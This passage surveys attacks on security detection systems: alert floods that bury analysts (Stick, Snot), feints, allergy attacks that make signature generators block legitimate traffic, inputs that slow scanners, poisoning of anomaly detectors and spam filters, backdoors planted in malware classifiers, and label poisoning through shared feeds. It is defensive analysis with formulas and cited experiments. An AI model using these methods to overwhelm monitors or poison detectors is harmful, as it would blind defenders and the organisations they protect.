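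A mail provider doesn't know which program each recipient will use to open an attachment. Jana and Shmatikov gave one malformed archive to three Linux applications. One extracted the contents with a warning, and the other two failed, even though one of those was only a graphical front end for the first. A detector would have to reproduce every application's treatment of damaged files, including its errors, and keep up with each new version.

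Rejecting every file that breaks its format's rules would cause too many false alarms. Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68 per cent of Windows program files in circulation have structural anomalies. Some formats, including PDF, have no generally agreed definition of a valid file.

A file can also be valid in two formats at once. The researchers joined a clean archive in one format to an infected archive in another, so the program used to open the file determined which contents came out. Twenty of the 36 scanners missed the virus. A router that must choose a single type cannot handle such a file correctly, however accurate it is. A router could instead send the file to the scanners for every matching type, but an attacker could then submit files that match many types and take a long time to scan. The pipeline would need a limit on how much scanning each file gets, and probably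 a rule for rejecting files that exceed it.

Another option is to rewrite each file in a standard form before scanning and delivering it. For a PDF, this might remove the comments in which Nasr and colleagues hid their changes. But the system can remove PDF comments only after the router has identified the file as a PDF. Rewriting also requires parsing the file, and a parsing error can carry over into the new version.

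Opening the file in the real application inside a sandbox avoids the need to write a second parser. This can work well for an organisation whose computers all have the same software, provided the sandbox matches them and imitates what users would do, such as agreeing to repair a damaged file. It is much less practical for a public mail service whose users have unknown systems. It also does not solve the problem described in Tarallo, where the same program behaves differently from one run to the next.

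A detector can match the application's reading of a file most closely on the recipient's own computer. Jana and Shmatikov propose splitting an application so that its parser runs with few privileges and passes its output to a malware detector before the rest of the application uses it. The detector works from the application's own reading, and malware that takes over the parser gains little. Developers would have to redesign their applications and agree on a common interface with antivirus products. The check would also come later in the kill chain, after the mail system had delivered the file.

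## Attacks that turn alarms, blocking and delay against the defender

An attacker who cannot evade a detector may still benefit from triggering it. Each alert takes up an analyst's time, each automatic block stops some traffic, and each close inspection uses computing power. An attacker can cause these effects even when the detector works exactly as designed.

### Stick and Snot

In March 2001 the FBI warned about an unreleased program called Stick, which reportedly "essentially disarms intrusion detection systems". *Fun with Packets*, by Stick's author, Giovanni, describes it as an attack on the people who handle alerts rather than on the network. The main target was Snort, a free intrusion detector that compares passing packets with a public list of signatures. Stick used that list to generate harmless packets that matched the signatures. Each packet raised an alert, and random sender addresses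 made the packets hard to filter out. Giovanni reports more than 450 alerts within two seconds, with the detector's processor at full load.

Another tool of the time, Snot, also read Snort's signatures. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) call such programs "IDS stimulators" and discuss their legitimate use in testing intrusion detection systems (IDSs).

Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, built a similar tool and kept it private. It could imitate almost all of Snort's several hundred signatures. They thought an attacker could use it to hide one real attack among many decoys, to make one organisation appear to attack another by forging sender addresses, or to discredit the detector's logs as evidence by planting alerts. An attacker could also repeat a harmless activity until the administrator dismissed it as a false alarm, then use the same activity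 in a real attack. Patton and colleagues found it difficult to say whether anyone was already doing this.

Brumley (2001), who had written a similar packet generator, was unimpressed by Stick. Replying to a message about it on a security mailing list, he compared it to ringing a neighbour's doorbell and running away. The comparison is fair for a single alert, but a flood of alerts can cause more lasting trouble. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008) lists three possible effects: the detector's storage fills up, the detector loses alerts or stops working, or the analyst can no longer tell real attacks from false ones.

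### What a flood does to the queue

Suppose a team can read 60 alerts a day and normally reads all 40 it receives. An attacker adds 540 decoys. If the analysts choose at random from the 580 alerts, they have a 60 in 580 chance, or about 10 per cent, of reading any particular real alert. Stick would need less than three seconds to produce the decoys at the speed Giovanni reports.

More generally, if the team can read K alerts, N arrive on a normal day and the attacker adds D, the chance is

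K / (N + D),

as long as the total is larger than K. Doubling the team raises the chance to about 21 per cent, but the attacker can push it back to 10 per cent by sending 1,120 decoys instead of 540. The extra decoys cost very little, while the extra analysts need salaries every month. Automating triage with a language model adds capacity more cheaply, but the model then has to read text that the attacker may have written.

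An intrusion that triggers several alerts is harder to hide among decoys. If five of the 580 alerts come from the same intrusion, the team has about a 42 per cent chance of reading at least one. The analyst must still recognise that alert as genuine, perhaps after closing 50 decoys in a row.

The example is generous because it gives the team room for 20 more alerts than it normally receives, whereas Giovanni says that organisations hire just enough people to handle the normal load. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) cites a 2015 Ponemon Institute report which found that organisations spent nearly 21,000 hours a year analysing false alarms, at an average cost of 1.27 million dollars. At 2,000 working hours a year each, that would occupy more than ten full-time employees. The estimate is over a decade old and does not separate accidental false alarms from deliberate ones, but it suggests that many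 teams were already busy with false alarms, as one would expect when real attacks are rare, and had little spare time for a flood of extra alerts.

### Making decoys more expensive

Snort's developers responded by making each decoy harder to produce. Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which two computers set up a connection before they exchange data. Snort had checked packets one at a time, so a single packet could raise an alert even if no connection existed. Version 1.8 tracked connections and ignored data sent outside them. To raise an alert, an outside attacker now had to send at least three packets and find a computer on the monitored network that would answer.

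This made floods harder to carry out but did not end them. Snort still had to raise alerts for some isolated packets, because some real attacks consist of a single packet and some protocols have no connections to track. Patton and colleagues also suggested changing the matching method at random, so that an attacker who knew the rules could not be certain of triggering them, but acknowledged that some attacks can be matched in only one way.

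### Throttling

Another approach is to limit how many alerts the detector passes on. A token bucket filter generates tokens at a fixed rate r and stores up to b of them. Each alert needs a token to pass, and the filter discards alerts that arrive when the bucket is empty. However many alerts the attacker triggers, at most

b + rt

of them can pass in t seconds. The stored tokens let a short burst of genuine alerts through, so the filter has little effect on a quiet day.

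*Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013) tested a token-bucket filter on a recorded flood of 587,482 packets sent in 80 seconds. Without the filter, the detector logged 300,299 alerts. With the filter set to one token per second and a bucket of ten, it logged 109, and the log shrank from about 472 megabytes to 172 kilobytes.

The filter cannot distinguish real alerts from decoys. Only about one alert in 2,750 passed through, so a real alert of the same kind arriving during the flood would have had little chance of reaching anyone. An attacker who knows about the filter can use decoys to empty the bucket before starting the real attack.

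The rate is also hard to choose. Even one alert per second adds up to 86,400 a day, and the team in the example can read 60. A separate filter for each signature stops a flood of one kind of alert from hiding another kind, but the detector in the test had about 1,600 signatures. If each filter received one token per second, an attacker who imitated every signature could get up to 1,600 alerts through per second.

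Tedesco and Aickelin also propose compressing the surplus alerts instead of discarding them. The detector stores one alert with a count of its repetitions, and can also keep the time of each one. By their calculation, the version with times would take up about 755 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the original log. An investigator can then reconstruct what happened, provided the alerts really were identical. The analyst on duty still sees a single line with a count of 300,000, and has no particular reason to suspect that one of those events was different.

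### Correlation and priority

Correlation groups alerts that could be steps in the same intrusion. One method uses an attack graph, which records the known weaknesses on each computer and what an intruder could do after exploiting each one. Analysts see only the alerts that fit a threatening sequence. In their 2008 work on strategic throttling, Tedesco and Aickelin gave each exploit in the graph its own token bucket, which limits the rate of alerts, so that a flood of one alert would not displace those for the other steps of an intrusion. This reduced 300,741 alerts to 696.

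The graph contains only known weaknesses, so alerts from a new exploit do not fit anywhere in it. In *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation*, Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) did not want to discard alerts that did not fit, so they throttled them by signature, which leaves them exposed to the problem described above. They also explain that a flood of decoys that do fit can fill the graph with irrelevant alerts and obscure the structure of a genuine attack. Their recording contained no multi-step intrusions, so they added plausible consequences themselves. The test therefore measured how much data the filter removed, but could not show whether a real intrusion would have remained visible.

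Grouping can also mislead analysts about what an attacker wants. Giovanni gives the example of an intruder searching a network for computers already infected with a particular trojan. If the intruder mixes this search into a much broader scan, the detector may report an ordinary port scan, and the response team trusts that description and never looks at the packets.

A team that prioritises reads the most serious alerts first. In the example, the team reads 60 alerts, so it is certain to read a real one if no more than 20 decoys rank above it, even if all 39 other ordinary alerts do too. But an attacker who has the signature list, as Stick's author did, could choose decoys that imitate the most serious attacks. If 60 decoys rank above the real alert, the team will not read it, whereas choosing alerts at random would give it a 10 per cent chance of being read. The team could instead read the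 top 50 alerts and ten chosen at random from the rest, which would give each lower-ranked alert about a 2 per cent chance.

### Feints and divided attention

Stick's decoys only looked like attacks, but the feints that Huang and Zhu consider are real hostile acts, carried out mainly to trigger alerts. In their example, an attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins produce so many alerts that the operators do not respond to the temperature sensors in time. Huang and Zhu call this an informational denial-of-service attack, which they define as a sequence of feints and real attacks against different targets.

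Their model includes the way new alerts interrupt an operator who is still examining an old one. In the simplest version, the operator drops the current alert whenever a new one appears. RADAMS, the system they propose, helps by making the next m alerts unnoticeable, so that the operator can keep working. Suppose alerts arrive at random at an average rate β, and the operator needs a time d to examine one. The chance of finishing is

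p × e^(−βd) × [1 + βd + (βd)²/2! + … + (βd)^m/m!],

where p is the chance that the operator can recognise the attack after a full examination. The rest of the formula is the chance that no more than m new alerts arrive during the time d. If p is 1 and an examination takes 20 seconds, the results are:

| Average time between alerts | No alerts hidden | Next three hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 14% | 86% |
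| 5 seconds | 2% | 43% |

The formula depends on β and d only through their product, so in this model an attacker who makes each alert take twice as long to examine does as much damage as one who sends twice as many alerts. Hiding alerts helps the operator finish, but at m = 3 the operator never looks at three of every four alerts, which may include the real attack.

RADAMS uses reinforcement learning, which improves its choices by trial and error, to decide how many alerts to hide after each type of alert. In simulations, it reduced the expected loss from an attack by 16 to 20 per cent, depending on the type of alert. The operators were also simulated and needed about 20 seconds or less on average to examine an alert, so these percentages are weak evidence of what a real team would gain.

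The results also depended on the resources needed for a feint. When a feint took a tenth of the resources of a real attack, and feints made up more than 80 per cent of all attacks, RADAMS brought no benefit. In the queue example, decoys make up 93 per cent of the alerts. When a feint took half the resources of a real attack, an attacker with fixed resources did the most damage by sending roughly equal numbers of both. Making convincing decoys harder to produce, as Snort's connection tracking did, may therefore help the defender more than managing the analysts' attention.

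### Making the defence block legitimate traffic

Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, can spread too quickly for people to respond, so in the early 2000s researchers built automatic signature generators to stop them. A generator collected suspicious traffic, looked for recurring byte sequences, and sent them to a filter at the edge of the network. According to Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), the early generators worked very well because every copy of a worm was nearly identical, but attackers would have an incentive to adapt if the generators were widely used.

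Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how an attacker could use a signature generator to block harmless traffic. Autograph, the generator they tested, treated traffic as suspicious if it came from computers that seemed to be scanning the network. Chung and Mok had two computers behave like scanners and then send pieces of an ordinary web page request. Autograph made signatures from the recurring pieces, and a filter that applied those signatures would have blocked legitimate visitors.

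The researchers targeted three pages on the website of the University of Texas computer science department. To make the attack harder, they first added to Autograph's list of forbidden signatures the byte sequences it would normally extract from requests for these pages and five related ones. The attack got around the list with pieces that overlapped two forbidden sequences. In every configuration where Autograph could produce a signature from these pieces, it did so in at least eight of ten rounds.

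The researchers replayed recorded attack traffic to Autograph without the other suspicious traffic it would encounter on a live network. They expected a larger attack to overcome this background noise but did not test that. The signatures also applied mainly to requests from Internet Explorer, the browser the researchers had used. Some would have blocked every request from that browser, far more than the attack needed.

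One defence is to compare each new signature with a store of normal traffic and reject it if it matches, but this takes time, which is a serious drawback against a fast worm. An attacker can also evade the check by targeting future traffic. Many news sites put the date in each article's address, so an attacker can predict part of next week's addresses. A signature containing next week's date passes the check because it matches nothing in the store, then starts blocking readers when that date arrives.

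In *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, Chung and Mok (2007) devised two attacks that a store of normal traffic could not stop, and tested them on two newer generators, Polygraph and Hamsa. Using a method based on how web pages link to one another, they estimated that the attacks would block between 10 and 100 per cent of requests to CNN, Amazon and Google. The figures do not come from an actual outage.

Chung and Mok trace the weakness to generators that choose bytes because they recur, without checking whether those bytes do any harm. A generator that analyses how an attack takes control of a program is harder to mislead, provided it confirms that control passes to the attacker's code. Having a person approve every signature would also stop many bad ones, but it would remove the speed that makes a generator worth using. Chung and Mok add that administrators tend to switch off systems that require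 such approval.

Antivirus companies face a similar risk because they also process large numbers of files automatically. In a presentation for the antivirus industry, Batchelder and Jia (2013) warned that attackers could submit crafted samples to cause widespread or targeted false positives, so that the antivirus program would remove or block legitimate files on customers' computers. The attacker needs no access to those computers, because the company's own update delivers the bad signature.

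An attacker can also exploit an existing signature. A scanner that looks for a byte pattern matches it regardless of who put it there. If an outsider can write text into a file that an organisation needs, such as a log of failed logins, they could insert a matching pattern that makes the scanner quarantine the whole log. The defender would then lose the record of the attack. Restricting signatures to the file types and positions where they make sense reduces this danger, though it may give real malware more places to hide.

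Giovanni wrote that automated responses were rare because they could deny service to their owners. An attacker may be able to decide what an automatic system blocks. Forged sender addresses, for instance, could lead a firewall to cut off a customer or supplier. If people must approve each response instead, an attacker can flood them with alerts. A limited automatic response, such as slowing a connection for a few minutes, does less harm when the alert is false and gives the team time to check.

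### Using up the detector's time

An attacker can also send inputs that take unusually long to examine. Suppose a signature requires three pieces of text in a certain order and at certain distances from each other. Most packets do not contain even the first piece, so the detector rejects them almost immediately. Now suppose an attacker sends a packet with 100 copies of each piece, none at the right distances. A detector that tries every combination may need

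100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000

attempts before it concludes that the packet does not match. That conclusion is correct, but meanwhile other packets are waiting. If each distance involves only two neighbouring pieces, the detector can remember which partial matches have already failed and finish in about 20,000 steps.

An attacker can slow a cascade with less unusual inputs, because the slow layers are already there. OBELISK's emulator needs 8.1 seconds per file, so a file that gets an uncertain score from the static model takes more than 30 times as long to process as one that the static model can classify alone. Suppose a mail system receives 100,000 files a day and sends 5,000 of them to the emulator, which takes 11.25 hours on one machine. If an attacker adds 10,000 files a day that all receive uncertain scores, the total number of files rises by only 10 per cent, but the machine needs 33.75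 hours for each day's work and the queue grows by nearly ten hours every day.

The attacker only has to keep these files' scores between the two thresholds. The files need not be malicious or fool any of the models. This is easier than evasion, which requires a score below the lower threshold and a program that still works as malware. Widening the uncertain range to catch more malware also makes it easier for the attacker to place files in that range.

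Some neural networks are easier to slow down than others. Many perform the same calculations for every input of a given size, so an attacker can slow them only by sending more or larger inputs. Others save time by stopping after a few layers when an early answer seems clear, so an attacker can slow them with inputs that stay ambiguous and force them to run every layer. An operator can plan for the slowest case, but this gives up much of the benefit of stopping early.

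### Failing open or closed

When a detector cannot keep up with its inputs, the system either fails open, letting the unexamined ones through, or fails closed, blocking them.

A monitor of the kind Ptacek and Newsham studied can only fail open, because it inspects copies of packets while the originals continue to their destination. An attacker can therefore overload the monitor and send the real attack while it is missing packets. A firewall or mail filter sits in the path of the traffic, so its operator can choose whether it passes or blocks traffic when overloaded.

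In the earlier cascade example, the static model cleared 4 per cent of malicious files and forwarded 6 per cent to a sandbox, which missed half of those. Suppose it also forwards 5 per cent of 9,900 benign attachments, or 495 files, and that the sandbox normally clears them all:

| State of the sandbox | Malicious files that get through | Benign files stopped after forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 7% | 0 |
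| Overloaded, fails open | 10% | 0 |
| Overloaded, fails closed | 4% | 495 |

The increase from 7 to 10 per cent is small because it is an average over ordinary malware. An attacker who deliberately crafts a file that the classifier scores as uncertain gets it through whenever the sandbox fails open. Failing closed stops that file but also holds back 495 legitimate attachments, which may be the aim of an attacker who wants to disrupt the business.

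The better choice depends on which loss would harm the organisation most, and it can differ between parts of the same message. If a mail system delivers an email's text before its attachment, as Safe Attachments can, an overload delays attached invoices but not conversations. Limiting the scanning time for each sender would also help by preventing one sender from using up the capacity others need, although an attacker with many addresses could get around the limit. However, employees who wait hours for attachments may start using private email accounts, which the organisation does not scan.

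### Does this count as attacking machine learning?

These attacks do not require a learned model, since Stick worked against fixed signatures and slow pattern matching is a problem in many kinds of software. Under Nguyen's definition, which depends on the model's purpose, they still count as attacks on a model whenever the attacker exploits a model's alerts, blocks or response times. Chung and Mok compare the allergy attack with the availability attacks through training data that Barreno and colleagues had described. They point out that a signature generator also has to choose which features to use, which gives an attacker another step to manipulate.

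A classifier that never made a mistake would ignore Stick's decoys, because the packets are harmless, and an equally accurate signature generator would never produce a signature for a normal web request. Better classification therefore helps defend against these two attacks. Even perfect classification would not stop feints, because repeated attempts to break into a database are hostile and deserve an alert. It also would not stop an input whose correct label takes too long to compute. For feints and delay, the number of analysts, the order in which they read alerts and the time limit on each inspection matter more than accuracy.

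An attacker could read Snort's public rules to learn which packets would raise an alert, but a private learned model gives no such list. The attacker could still replay known malware, which a good model should flag. Patton and colleagues expected detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like to have the same weakness, but they tested only Snort. Tedesco and Aickelin also sent their recorded floods to a signature detector. These experiments therefore don't show how many decoys a learned classifier would pass on to analysts. A company could test its own pipeline by flooding a copy of it with decoys, planting one real attack among them, and timing how long an analyst takes to open the alert for the real attack.

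## Attacks through retraining, tuning and shared labels

Malware and legitimate software both change over time (concept drift), so the owner of a security classifier has to keep updating it. The new training data comes from the classifier's own verdicts, analysts' corrections, users who click "not spam", and outside feeds such as VirusTotal. Any file an attacker sends may end up in the next training set, so attackers can influence what the updated classifier accepts.

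An attacker can change a classifier's behaviour by contributing training samples, by influencing the labels that other people or products give to samples, or by provoking operators into changing a threshold. A threshold change affects the next file scanned, while the other two methods take effect only when the model is retrained.

### What enters the training set

The mail system in the earlier example flagged 189 of 10,000 attachments and passed the other 9,811, ten of which were malicious. If the provider trains the next model on these verdicts, the model learns that those ten files are benign. Ten unrelated mistakes would hardly matter, because they make up only 0.1 per cent of the passed files. But if all ten are variants of one program, the model gets ten consistent examples of that program labelled harmless.

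Analysts' corrections may not fix this, because analysts mostly look at alerts. They relabel the 99 false alarms as benign but rarely open a file that the system passed, so most of their corrections make the detector more lenient. Random checks of passed files would produce some corrections that make it stricter, but an analyst who opened 100 passed files would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding a malicious one.

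Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) explain in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* that labelling new malware takes either manual reverse-engineering, in which an expert works out what a program does from its code, or slow analysis in a sandbox. Neither is practical for all of the hundreds of thousands of new samples that appear daily. Defenders can instead label a small selection of new files, which gives each label more influence, or take labels from a shared service.

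### Moving the average

The effect of training samples is easiest to calculate for a simple anomaly detector, which learns what normal events look like and flags anything too different. Suppose it represents each event as a point, calculates the mean of n accepted points, and flags any point further than R from that mean. It adds each new event it accepts to its data and recalculates the mean.

The attacker wants the detector to accept an attack that lies a distance d outside the boundary and would currently raise an alert. The attacker first sends harmless events that lie right on the boundary, in the direction of the planned attack. Each one moves the mean about R/n in that direction. The boundary moves with the mean, so the next event can lie slightly further out. Once the mean has moved by d, the detector accepts the attack.

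The number of events this takes depends on whether the detector forgets. If it keeps every point, each new one counts for less than the one before, and after i events the mean has moved by

R × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ R × ln(1 + i/n).

Setting this equal to d gives

i ≈ n × (e^(d/R) − 1).

If the detector keeps only a fixed window of n points and drops an old one for each new one, every event moves the mean by the full R/n, and the attacker needs

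i = n × d/R.

With n = 1,000, the two formulas give:

| Distance of the attack beyond the boundary | Events needed if the detector keeps everything | Events needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18R | 197 | 180 |
| R | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3R | about 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5R | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Nelson and Joseph proved the exponential result in 2006 for a detector that keeps every data point. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, proved it differently and added the result for a fixed window. The second formula is exact if the detector removes a point equal to the current mean each time, and holds on average if it removes one at random. Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the old point closest to the new one, which should keep the data more varied. In simulations the attack still advanced linearly, and with many features it was about as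 fast as against the simpler rule.

Forgetting old records helps the attacker because every new event stays equally influential. The detector needs that influence to adapt to legitimate changes. When a company moves to new web software, for example, old records would otherwise outweigh the new ones for months. Doubling the window doubles the attacker's work, but the detector also takes about twice as long to adjust to the new software.

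Keeping all the training data protects well only against attacks that look very unusual. Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and 69 attacks of 20 kinds. The attacks lay only 0.06R to 0.18R beyond the boundary, where the two columns of the table hardly differ. With the fixed window, the attacker never had to replace more than 35 per cent of the original data. The mean moved about half as fast as in theory, partly because they had to build the injected events from pieces of real requests.

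### How much of the traffic the attacker supplies

These formulas assume that all new events come from the attacker. In practice, normal events keep arriving and pull the mean back. If the mean has already moved by D, an average normal event pulls it back by D/n, while an attacker's event pushes it forward by R/n. Let ν be the attacker's share of the events. The two effects balance when νR = (1 − ν)D, so on average the mean can never move further than

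R × ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the events can move the mean by about 0.05R, however long the attack goes on. To move it by 3R, the attacker must supply more than 75 per cent. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker needed between 5 and 15 per cent of the traffic for the 20 kinds of attack on the web server. They simulated one of these attacks, for which the formula gave a minimum of 15.2 per cent, and it failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16.

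Limiting how much training data any one sender can contribute is therefore a strong defence in this model, and it takes much less work than inspecting every event. It is weaker against an attacker with many addresses. An attacker can also produce fifteen per cent of the traffic far more easily on a quiet internal server than on a busy public site.

The limit depends on the detector always accepting normal events. Once the mean has moved far enough, the detector may start to reject some of them, and the rejected events no longer pull the mean back. But these rejections are false alarms, which the operator can count. The longer *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, also by Kloft and Laskov, considers a detector that stops learning when its false-positive rate gets too high, and finds that this significantly reduces the effect of poisoning. However, a legitimate change in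 traffic can also raise the false-positive rate, which stops learning when the detector needs to adapt.

### When operators move the threshold

Kloft and Laskov keep the threshold R fixed while the mean moves. They note that operators usually set such a threshold by hand after looking at false alarms, and that an attacker could also poison R if the detector learned it automatically. Setting R by hand still leaves some risk, because an attacker can cause the false alarms that operators look at. Nguyen's scenario, in which borderline cases lead analysts to relax a model, depends on the attacker's ability to influence what analysts see.

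Suppose a team tolerates 100 false alerts a day and sets its threshold each morning so that the previous day's benign events would have produced that many. The threshold is 0.7, and a certain malicious program scores 0.8. An attacker sends 150 harmless events that score 0.9, and the analysts correctly label all of them as false alarms. The next morning, the team's rule raises the threshold above 0.9, and the malicious program no longer triggers an alert, even though the model hasn't changed.

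The team could test a proposed threshold on past attacks before adopting it. If the new threshold would have missed 120 of 400 known attacks, the team should first find out where the new alerts came from, although analysts will have to handle the extra alerts in the meantime. Suppressing only alerts that resemble the 150 events would reduce the analysts' workload sooner and leave the threshold at 0.7, but an attacker could then try to make malware resemble those events.

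### Poisoning signatures, spam filters and traffic monitors

An automatic signature generator learns from worm traffic, which the worm's author writes. Allergy attacks exploit this to make the generator block legitimate visitors. In 2006, Newsome and colleagues studied attacks that instead make it learn signatures that miss the worm. The worm's author adds irrelevant byte patterns to copies of the worm, and the generator treats them as essential parts of the worm. Later copies leave out some of these patterns and no longer match the signatures.

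An invented example shows why this is hard to fix by collecting a few more samples. Suppose each copy contains each of 1,000 irrelevant patterns with a probability of 90 per cent, and the generator requires every pattern that appeared in all the copies it has collected. After k copies, the chance that the signature matches a new copy is

(1 − 0.9^k × 0.1)^1000.

That is practically zero after ten copies, 1.4 per cent after 30, 60 per cent after 50 and 98 per cent after 80. The generator can learn the right signature by waiting for more copies, but a fast worm spreads in the meantime. A generator that accepts a match on only some of the patterns needs fewer copies but risks more false alarms.

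The attack on the SpamBayes filter described earlier relied on correctly labelled spam. A simplified calculation shows how 1 per cent of the training messages can do so much damage. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. The word "tender" appears in ten legitimate messages and one spam message, so its spam score is 1/(1 + 10), or 9 per cent. The attacker then sends 100 spam messages that each contain a whole dictionary. The word now appears in 101 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score, adjusted for the slightly larger number of spam messages, is 91 per cent. The scores of common words change much less, but the same 100 messages raise the scores of thousands of uncommon words.

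Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if it makes the filter worse on a trusted set. This worked well against the dictionary messages, which harm the filter's performance on almost any mail. It did not work against an attack aimed at a particular future email, because the trusted set contained nothing like that email. Testing each message also takes a lot of computation, and somebody has to keep the trusted set up to date.

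In 2009, Rubinstein, Nelson, Huang and colleagues studied a monitor that learned the main ways traffic on a large network normally varies and flagged variation that did not fit. An attacker who planned to flood one route could first send irregular extra traffic along it, so that the monitor learned to treat large changes there as normal. In a slower version, the attacker increased the extra traffic a little each week, which made it harder to notice.

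Their defence used robust statistics, which a few extreme values cannot move far. If a link carries 10, 11, 9, 10 and 60 units of traffic on five days, the mean is 20 but the median is still 10. The poisoning affected a robust version of the monitor much less. But robust measures also discount rare but legitimate events, such as a monthly backup, so the monitor may keep raising alarms about them. The median also offers less protection if the attacker supplies most of the values.

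### Backdoors in malware classifiers

The attacks described so far make a detector worse on a whole class of inputs, which a careful operator might notice. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. The model handles everything else normally, so its accuracy on a test set hardly changes. The attacker adds the trigger to malware before sending it, and the model labels the file benign.

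Attackers usually can't choose the labels of the files they contribute, because antivirus companies check the files. Attackers can instead put the trigger into harmless programs, which the companies correctly label benign. The trigger still has to influence the model, so in 2021 Severi and others selected influential features for it using Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features according to how much each contributed.

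Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, focused on the harmless programs instead. A detector that already recognises a program as benign can label it correctly without learning the trigger. The researchers therefore added bytes that made the programs look malicious to the detector without changing the programs' behaviour. The trigger was then the one thing these files had in common, so the detector learned to associate it with the benign label.

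They used 20,000 malicious and 20,000 benign Windows programs, four-fifths of them for training. The targets were two neural networks that read a file's raw bytes, MalConv and a later version, MalConvGCG. Both had already learned from another collection, and the researchers updated them with the new files, as an antivirus company might. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, 320 of the 32,000 training files were poisoned. The table gives the average share of malicious test files with the trigger that got past the updated detector over five runs:

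| Detector | Poisoned share | Trigger only | RAMP, bytes in unused space | RAMP, bytes in a newly made gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 1% | 5% | 73% | 65% |
| MalConv | 10% | 31% | 73% | 77% |
| MalConvGCG | 1% | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| MalConvGCG | 10% | 27% | 46% | 38% |

Accuracy on ordinary files stayed between 98 and 99 per cent throughout. Xin and colleagues report a success rate of more than 90 per cent on MalConv with 1 per cent poisoned data, but that figure describes some individual runs, not the average. Results at that poisoning rate had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. MalConvGCG resisted the random trigger in the table much better. However, with a trigger from an earlier attack that searches for an effective pattern, 1 per cent poisoning let 65 per cent of the malware past MalConvGCG without RAMP and more than 99 per cent with RAMP.

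Checking labels would not have removed the poisoned files, although it does stop more careless poisoning. The researchers submitted 200 of the files to VirusTotal, where about 0.5 products flagged each one on average. A rule that treats a file as malicious if at least five products flag it would have mislabelled 1 per cent of them as malicious. When the researchers instead started from bytes copied from real malware, at least five products flagged 97 per cent of the files, and the attack no longer worked.

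Three defences designed for backdoors also did poorly. The first mixes a suspicious input with clean content and flags it if the verdict stays unusually stable. It missed every triggered file in the test. The second removes parts of the network that clean files rarely activate. It reduced the attack's success on MalConv from 95 to 89 per cent. The third looks for training files that the model learns unusually easily. It isolated none of MalConv's 320 poisoned files and reduced accuracy on ordinary files to 56 per cent. On MalConvGCG it eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance.

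These experiments show that a single static model can learn a backdoor from correctly labelled files. They show less about a whole pipeline, in which signatures and a sandbox would still examine the malware. The attacker also needs the detector's scores while preparing the poisoned files, and has to get enough of those files into the training data. Poisoning 1 per cent of a million-file update would take 10,000 files. Xin and colleagues confirmed that 1,000 poisoned programs per method still had a valid structure, but did not run them.

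### Labels that spread through shared feeds

Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal. Many researchers use its verdicts as training labels, and antivirus companies use the submitted files to keep their products current. An attacker can therefore reach many detectors through one public website.

*ATLAS*, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE, includes a suspected case. According to the version recorded by AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in one family of ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment). Someone had submitted many samples to a sharing platform within a short time. All had the same compilation time, and their code was 74 to 98 per cent alike. The researchers found that a program that automatically rewrites code had produced the variants.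 Some could not run, but products still classified them as that ransomware family.

The case shows that outsiders can put large numbers of artificial samples into a shared feed and that products will label them. It is weaker evidence of successful poisoning, because the record contains no measurements of any detector before and after the submissions and does not show that the submitter meant to damage one. The ransomware label may also be correct for some purposes when a copy is broken and can do no harm.

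In *MalFusion*, Shaila G and Faloutsos tested the loop more directly in 2024, using the 71 products then on VirusTotal. They inserted extra characters into text strings, such as status messages, in the source code of malware for internet-connected devices. The malware removed these characters when it ran. The average number of products that detected the files fell from more than 20 to about two or three. Within two weeks it was back to about 20, so the products had learned from the submissions in some way.

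The researchers then put strings from the malware, including altered ones, into a harmless program that sorts numbers, and many products flagged it. With strings from Mirai, a malware family that infects such devices, 89 per cent of the harmless files received the Mirai label and 5 per cent passed as benign. The ten products that detected the most malware were also more likely to make this mistake. A company that chose its product by detection rate alone could therefore make it easier for outsiders to get legitimate software flagged.

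All the benign test files came from the harmless program, which was only 41 lines long. A large commercial program would contain much more evidence that it was legitimate, so the same strings might have less effect. The experiment also doesn't show whether the products learned through a neural network, an automatic signature or an analyst, though the result is the same for the owner of a wrongly flagged program.

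Voting among products helps only if their mistakes are independent. If a file is labelled malicious when five products flag it, and four companies copy a fifth, one wrong verdict is enough to mislabel the file. Defenders can give less weight to products that usually agree, wait a few weeks before using a new label, or run a sample of the files themselves. Waiting gives products time to correct their mistakes, but *MalFusion* shows that it also gives a planted pattern time to spread, and the detector meanwhile lacks examples of the newest malware.

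### Detectors built to adapt

Li and colleagues tested AdvDA, a detector designed to handle the drift that prompts retraining. It learns from many older labelled files and a few recent ones, looking for features that work for both periods. They updated it for five successive months and attacked each version.

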